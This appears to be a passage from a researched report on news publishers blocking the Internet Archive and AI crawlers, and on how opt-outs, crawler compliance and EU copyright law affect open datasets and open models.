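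The lack of a confirmed case is only limited evidence that AI companies haven't collected news through the Archive. A publisher can't see who reads its articles on the Archive's servers, and AI companies rarely disclose what they train on. The Archive can see the traffic, but someone running a scraper on rented machines doesn't have to identify the company they work for. The publishers have shown that AI companies could collect news this way, and perhaps that they would want to, but not that any company has done so.

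Publishers may have reasons to block the Archive even without such proof. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder and a critic of the blocks, thinks publishers use them to protect licensing deals. The News/Media Alliance also accuses Common Crawl of undercutting such deals. Kendra Albert, a media lawyer, suggests that in a lawsuit, publishers may also find it simpler to defend blocking every bot than to explain why they allow some. Both are conjectures about motive, but they fit the Times, which sells licences and is suing OpenAI.

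### The Archive's safeguards

Graham calls the fear of scraping unfounded and says the Wayback Machine is built for human readers. The Archive limits how fast visitors can request pages, filters and monitors traffic, and works with Cloudflare to detect bots. At the request of the Times and some other publishers, it has switched off the feature that lists a site's captured addresses. It does offer bulk access to a collection of US government material. Its terms allow use of the collections only for scholarship or research.

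These measures slow large-scale copying without ruling it out. Graham says they "reduce if not eliminate" bulk access, especially to certain news organisations' pages. Unlike a block on the crawler, they also protect articles already in the Archive, including the decades of Times articles captured before 2025. Those older articles may be worth more than the latest news to a company assembling a training set, but new articles matter more for a chatbot that answers questions about current events, and blocking the crawler does help keep those out of the Archive.

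The safeguards can also hinder research. Albert points out that researchers who study bias or discrimination online use the same tools as commercial scrapers. A system that counts requests may be unable to distinguish a historian comparing 10,000 archived front pages from an AI company.

### What journalists and historians stand to lose

In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compared the blocks to a newspaper publisher forbidding libraries to keep copies of its paper. It said that Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million news articles held by the Archive, in 249 languages, and that archived copies are often the only record of how an article first read. The EFF also argued that fair use, which protects the copying that search engines depend on, must protect archives too. Albert thinks the archives' case is strong but notes that the Supreme Court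 has not ruled on the question, and that the law on scraping itself is harder to predict.

More than 200 journalists have signed a letter supporting the Wayback Machine. Save the Archive's *200 Journalists Applaud the Internet Archive’s Role In Preserving the Public Record* publishes the letter with their accounts of using it. When the Vancouver police rewrote a press release and then accused the reporter Brishti Basu of falsifying information, Basu used an archived copy to show that the text had changed. Bozorgmehr Sharafedin and colleagues at Reuters used the Archive to uncover a defunct system through which the CIA had communicated with informants in Iran. A public petition followed, and by June more than 20,000 people had called on The Atlantic, The New York Times and USA Today to stop blocking the Archive, according to Fight for the Future's *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times,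 and USA Today* (2026).

Both examples show how useful the Wayback Machine is, but neither involves a page that a newspaper's block would have kept out of the archive. Accounts from people who needed old journalism are more relevant to the dispute. B.J. Mendelson covers parts of New York State that have little local news left, and relies on archived articles from outlets that have closed or barely function. The Lawrence Times, a local news site, pointed readers to archived copies when its site was down for several days.

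Larger outlets disappear too. The Wayback Machine holds nearly half a million articles from the defunct MTV News and more than 250,000 from Salon, which has announced its closure, according to the Internet Archive's *Preserving 30 Years of Salon Journalism*. Graham says the Wayback Machine has been the only way to read the pages of Hong Kong's Apple Daily since its political shutdown. Nobody knows which of the papers now blocking the Archive will close, but local papers seem to be at more risk than the Times. Still, a senior researcher at the Times told Graham that staff had found material in the Wayback Machine that they couldn't find in the paper's own archives.

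Most publishers do not block the Internet Archive. The Archive runs a project with the Poynter Institute and the organisation Investigative Reporters and Editors that offers local newsrooms free archiving. More than 300 newsrooms take part, nearly as many as Nieman Lab found restricting the Archive.

### The End of Term Archive

Common Crawl reported that the defences of some US government websites accidentally blocked the 2024 crawl for the End of Term Archive. No dispute over AI was involved. The Internet Archive has taken part in the project since 2004. The partners crawl in phases, before and during the election and then before and after the inauguration.

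A crawler mistakenly blocked before the inauguration can't go back for the old version after a new administration has changed the site. Glenn Kessler, a former Washington Post fact checker, needed preserved reports and data to examine the Trump administration's claims about the aid agency USAID, because the government had taken down the agency's website. A preference signal would not have helped a crawler that the defences had shut out. The sites' operators needed to configure their defences to admit it.

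### Could a usage signal replace the blocks?

A newspaper that objects only to training could readmit the Archive and publish `train-ai=n`, since capture and replay fall under none of the three aipref categories. The Baltimore Banner says it blocks the Archive because chatbots might cite the source of its articles improperly, according to Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026). Because that objection concerns how chatbots use articles in their answers, `ai-use=n` would fit it better than `train-ai=n`.

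But a program that scrapes the Wayback Machine never visits the newspaper's site, so the preference would have to be attached to each replayed page, as with Common Crawl's copies. Even then, Tanu I and Corinne Cath warn in *Creepy AI Crawlers Are Turning the Internet into a Haunted House* (2025) that many AI companies don't appear to respect such measures. Blocking capture leaves scrapers no new copies to take. A signal relies on the cooperation of everyone who might scrape the copies, while a robots.txt block relies on the Archive's, which Masnick says it has usually given when owners didn't want their pages kept.

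The EFF also has doubts about the standards process. Writing on Techdirt in June 2026, EFF lawyer Tori Noble accused some companies of trying to build their business models into IETF standards and cited the Archive's work as a benefit of open crawling.

A signal would be a closer substitute for a block if the Archive also withheld the articles from its APIs and address searches, as it does for The Guardian. An anonymous site operator, commenting on Techdirt's article, proposed going further and giving the Archive a private feed under embargo. This would preserve the articles for historians and keep scrapers out until the embargo ended, but reporters also couldn't use the feed to check whether a newspaper had quietly rewritten a story that morning.

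## Open datasets and open models: does blocking hurt them more than large companies?

Publishers block crawlers mainly to keep their work from large AI companies, but several critics say the blocks hurt researchers and people who build open models more. Badii and colleagues argue that when a site opts out, whoever receives the signal has to work out whether a use is still lawful. Large platforms can pay lawyers to do that, but small operators and open-source developers often can't.

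EFF warned in its June 2026 article that proposals from Web Bot Auth, an IETF working group separate from aipref, could shut researchers, archivists and startups out of the open web if they can't pay for automated access. The proposals would let sites identify crawlers cryptographically and admit only those on an approved list. EFF's concern about aipref is that its signals could become legally binding in some countries.

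*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) called academic and non-commercial users "secondary victims" of a conflict between creators and mostly commercial developers. In *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone*, Longpre extended the point to crawlers unrelated to AI. In a passage reproduced by Library Learning Space, Longpre added that big publishers often block all crawlers, even after signing deals with AI companies that want the data to themselves.

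The claim that blocking hurts open projects more than large companies rests on several differences in access to data. Large companies can buy licences, run their own crawlers and keep pages they copied years ago, and some operate search engines that sites can't block without losing search traffic. Small teams mostly depend on shared crawls. Developers of any size who obey opt-outs also lose pages that those who ignore them keep.

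### Which crawlers sites block

Longpre and colleagues studied the 2,000 largest sites in each of three open training datasets (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), plus 10,000 random sites. They used the Wayback Machine to check each site's robots.txt file monthly from 2016 to April 2024, and measured the share of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from sites that fully blocked at least one of seven organisations. That share rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024 across the full datasets, and from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year on the largest sites. Most individual crawlers lost less than these figures suggest, because the measure counted all of a site's tokens even if the site blocked only OpenAI.

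Later counts use different lists of sites, so they don't extend that trend line. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in autumn 2025 that 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites blocked OpenAI's GPTBot. In October 2026, Lawenda found opt-outs on 0.70% of listed German sites and 3.82% of Czech ones. Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest, depending on the country.

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* adds figures for a dataset of captioned images. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts (2025) for 11.6 million samples from the dataset's 50 largest domains.

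| Crawler fully blocked | Tokens on C4's largest sites, April 2024 | Million most visited sites, autumn 2025 | Image–text samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (training) | 25.9% | 10.6% | 46.5% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% | 9.5% | 27.1% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% | 9.1% | 19.4% |
| Google (AI training) | 9.8% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Google (search) | 1.0% | 4.0% | 0% |

On these figures, OpenAI is the main target of blocking. Longpre and colleagues thought the pattern favoured less well-known developers, because site owners forget to list them or have never heard of them. A small team with its own crawler might therefore be able to crawl sites that block GPTBot, unless those sites also use a bot defence that treats unfamiliar visitors as suspicious.

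Few small teams crawl the web themselves, and sites block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, about as often as they block Anthropic's. Blocking CCBot cuts off one of OpenAI's several sources, but it may cut off a university lab's only one. AI opt-outs don't always include CCBot. In Lawenda's random sample of Slovak domains, about half of the sites that opted out named it.

### Search engines, licences and old copies

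Sites tolerate search crawlers because search engines send them readers. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages in mid-2025 for every visitor Google sent to a site, while the ratio was 1,700 to one for OpenAI and 73,000 to one for Anthropic. Between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many sites blocked AI crawlers as blocked traditional search crawlers.

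*terms.txt* (2026) cites Cloudflare's description of a small site's choice as one between allowing AI training and losing discoverability. That is too stark in Google's case, because a site can refuse training for Google's Gemini models by blocking Google-Extended in robots.txt and still appear in search. But Google still holds a fresh copy of the page, and the site depends on Google's policy to limit how it is used. This advantage belongs to companies with a search engine rather than to large AI companies in general.

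There is less evidence about licences. Some newspapers admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements and block other crawlers, which fits Longpre's point about exclusivity. This doesn't show what they would have charged a research group, or whether any of them would have given it free access.

Small teams can use old copies of web pages as easily as large companies can. In FineWeb-Edu, a free dataset of educational text drawn from Common Crawl, more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to CCBot by August 2025. Anyone can still download that text, which gives an advantage to any team willing to ignore opt-outs made after the pages were copied.

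Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. In FineWeb, the larger dataset behind FineWeb-Edu, the highly rated outlets' share of tokens fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. Blocking probably explains some of the fall, but the comparison can't separate its effect from other changes in the crawl. The share of FineWeb that qualified as educational rose slightly over a similar period, so open web data has not become worse in every respect.

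### Which crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested compliance on a busy Duke University website. They put up four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each, from almost no restrictions to a ban on every page. Eight crawlers, including Googlebot, were exempt from the stricter rules at the university's request. The researchers measured compliance with the full ban as the share of a crawler's requests that were for robots.txt alone, since a crawler has to read that file to detect the ban.

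Under the full ban, OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, Amazonbot and the crawler of Semantic Scholar, a non-profit's academic search engine, all scored 100% for compliance. PerplexityBot scored 20%, Apple's Applebot 4% and ByteDance's Bytespider 3%. Headless browsers, which run without a screen and are popular with scrapers, scored 1%. The numbers come from a single site, and impostors using a crawler's name may have lowered some of them. Still, compliance did not follow size in these results, since OpenAI and a non-profit both scored 100% while Apple and ByteDance, two very large companies, scored below 5%.

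Companies can also fetch pages while a user waits for an answer. OpenAI's fetcher, ChatGPT-User, obeyed the full ban at Duke, but *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to it because a person starts the request. Anthropic makes no such exception. *terms.txt* reports that in August 2025 Cloudflare documented Perplexity using undeclared crawlers on sites that had disallowed its declared one. Unlike an archived dataset, live fetching gives these companies a way around one effect of the blocks, because it keeps a chatbot's answers current without adding to its training data.

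### What a model loses without the blocked pages

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested whether respecting opt-outs puts model builders at a serious disadvantage. They trained otherwise identical models with and without opted-out pages, each with 1.5 billion parameters and trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. To exclude those pages, they started from FineWeb-Edu and removed documents from sites that, as of January 2025, disallowed crawlers on a list that included CCBot and GPTBot. This removed 8% of the tokens.

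On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 and the one trained without opted-out sites averaged 42.8, which is effectively no difference. Fan and colleagues then removed 1,158 news sites, whether or not they had opted out. This cut another 4% of the tokens, and the average was 42.6. They think the scores barely changed partly because other sites had copied the news articles. When they applied the opt-outs, the share of documents containing a long passage that matched a New York Times article fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%.

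The compliant model did worse on facts that come from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead. A second experiment showed a gap in medicine. The researchers took a compliant model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, in some runs restoring the opted-out pages from one field. With pages from medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central, its score on a test of biomedical research questions rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and on health and science facts from 44.5 to 46.9. Restoring news or mathematics and science made no clear difference. The medical pages contained about 10 billion tokens, compared with roughly 1 billion for news, so their quantity may have mattered as well as their subject. In a shorter run, the biomedical score didn't improve.

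These results weaken the claim that blocking severely harms open models, but the models tested were small. Small models absorb fewer facts than large ones, and Fan and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap grows with size. The experiment also only covers opt-outs as of January 2025, and it doesn't test whether compliance hurts a small team more than a company that has licences for the missing pages.

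### Apertus and the Common Pile

Two larger projects have since tried to build competitive models under such restrictions. One is Apertus, which the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. They applied websites' opt-outs retroactively, so if a site had recently blocked AI crawlers, they also removed it from crawls made years earlier. They reported results close to those of the best fully open models on multilingual tests.

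Apertus is strong evidence that a builder can honour opt-outs and still produce a useful large model. It is weaker evidence about small teams, because its developers had access to a national supercomputer. They also applied opt-outs to old copies, which meant giving up material that less careful builders, large or small, can keep using.

The Common Pile, a dataset built by a group that included the non-profit lab EleutherAI, avoids most of the argument about consent by using only openly licensed and public domain text. Its first version, from June 2025, contains 8 terabytes from 30 sources. The group trained two models of 7 billion parameters on it, one on 1 trillion tokens and one on 2 trillion. Overall, they performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on ordinary web text with similar amounts of computation. They did worse on some tests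 of everyday common sense, and the Llama models were already two years old by 2025.

Openly licensed text can fill some of the gaps that blocks leave. BioMed Central publishes open-access research, so a dataset builder can get many of its papers from public repositories. But the Common Pile also includes web pages with Creative Commons licences that its builders found through Common Crawl. If a host or platform blocks CCBot, those pages drop out of later crawls, even though their authors allow anyone to reuse them.

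### Research under EU copyright law

The aipref drafts no longer contain a passage on research, but European law treats research separately. The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining. Under Article 3, research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may copy works to which they have lawful access in order to mine them for scientific research, and rightsholders can't opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. Lawenda notes that the directive also protects the Article 3 exception, but not the Article 4 exception, against contrary contract terms. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect Article 4 reservations.

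Under the directive, a research organisation must be non-profit, reinvest its profits in research or have a recognised public-interest mission. It doesn't qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. The main case on who qualifies is one in Hamburg against LAION, a German non-profit. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, LAION published a dataset of more than 5.85 billion image–text pairs for training AI. While building it, LAION downloaded a photograph by Robert Kneschke from a stock agency whose site prohibited automated downloading, and analysed whether the image matched its description.

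Kneschke sued LAION and lost in September 2024. The Regional Court held that compiling the dataset counted as research, because research includes preparatory steps aimed at later knowledge. The Higher Regional Court rejected the appeal on 10 December 2025, as it announced in *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025). It accepted that LAION could rely on the research exception as a non-commercial association set up for AI research, according to Hogan Lovells' summary of the ruling. The appeal judges went further than the first court, which had relied on that exception alone, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. They also found that the agency's plain-language ban was insufficient as an opt-out, heise online's *AI Training* reports. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026 and had not ruled by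 October.

If the ruling stands, a group needn't be a university to count as a research organisation, and publishing a dataset for others can count as research. That would help LAION and similar non-profits a good deal. It wouldn't help a startup or hobbyist who trains an open model, since they fall under Article 4, as OpenAI does. Article 3 also doesn't require websites to admit crawlers. LAION's dataset contains links instead of images, so each new user has to download the images again, and a server block will stop a university just as it would stop a company.

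The case also supports Badii and colleagues' point about legal costs, since LAION has had to defend one download through three levels of court. The rules also vary between countries. A court in Amsterdam ruled that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not a sufficient opt-out, while a court in Budapest accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. A company with a legal department can plan for these differences, but a small team may simply leave the data out. The number of teams that do this is unknown.

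### Passing preferences on with a model

Draft 08 of the aipref vocabulary has a clause that would affect open models in particular. In section 3.3, Keller and Thomson write that complying with preferences about training also includes conveying those preferences with the model "when it is distributed". A developer could meet this requirement by describing the full range of preferences attached to the training data, or by stating which kinds of use are consistent with them. A note in the draft marks the section as provisional because the working group hasn't decided whether to include it.

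For a general-purpose chatbot, the clause would probably change little. A compliant developer would already have left out every page marked `train-ai=n`, and it isn't clear how a preference about search or AI Use would restrict a finished model. The clause matters more for models that the vocabulary treats as exceptions, such as a university's hate-speech classifier trained on pages that refuse AI training. If the university published the weights, section 3.3 would have it tell users that the preferences allow classification but not text generation. This would at least warn someone who planned to turn the classifier into a chatbot.

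A sentence in the model's documentation could do that. Describing every preference in a web-scale dataset would take far more work, and would often be impossible when the pages came from a copy that had lost its signals. Companies that sell access to a model without releasing its weights probably don't "distribute" it, though the draft doesn't define the word. The duty would then fall mostly on open releases, but only on those whose developers had chosen to follow the preferences.

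### The case against an exemption

Publishers have good reason to distrust a general exemption for research, because data that a non-profit collects can end up in commercial products. Stability AI, for example, trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on LAION's data. D Young & Co's *Robert Kneschke v LAION eV* notes that the first Hamburg court applied the research exception regardless of whether the dataset could later train commercial systems. Article 4 still lets a rightsholder object to a company's own copying, but the rightsholder first has to find out about it.

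An exemption for non-commercial models is hard to apply because, as Badii and colleagues themselves explain, a general model can't discard what it learned from restricted data when a customer starts paying. Its developer would have to omit that data altogether or train separate models for separate uses. They consider both options impractical. The exemption is even harder to apply to an open model, since anyone may download the weights and build a business on them.

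A creator may also object to AI training itself. An illustrator who doesn't want software to imitate their style has little reason to object less when a university trains it. This reasoning seems right for a newspaper that has deliberately blocked AI crawlers, and an open-model team's small size doesn't refute it.

The argument is less convincing where nobody made a deliberate choice. On Lawenda's five national lists, platform and hosting defaults produced between 15% and 78% of all opt-outs. At the Polish shop platform IdoSell, which blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant changes the setting, 95% of shops had the block in place. Where owners had to switch an opt-out on, at most 2.1% did. A default is therefore poor evidence of what owners want, though many may be glad of it.

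Some site owners do distinguish between commercial and non-commercial use. Longpre and colleagues found that sites whose terms of service allow only non-commercial use often also restrict crawlers in robots.txt, which may keep out academic crawlers that the terms would have allowed. Neither robots.txt nor the current aipref vocabulary lets these owners tell crawlers that they accept some research use.
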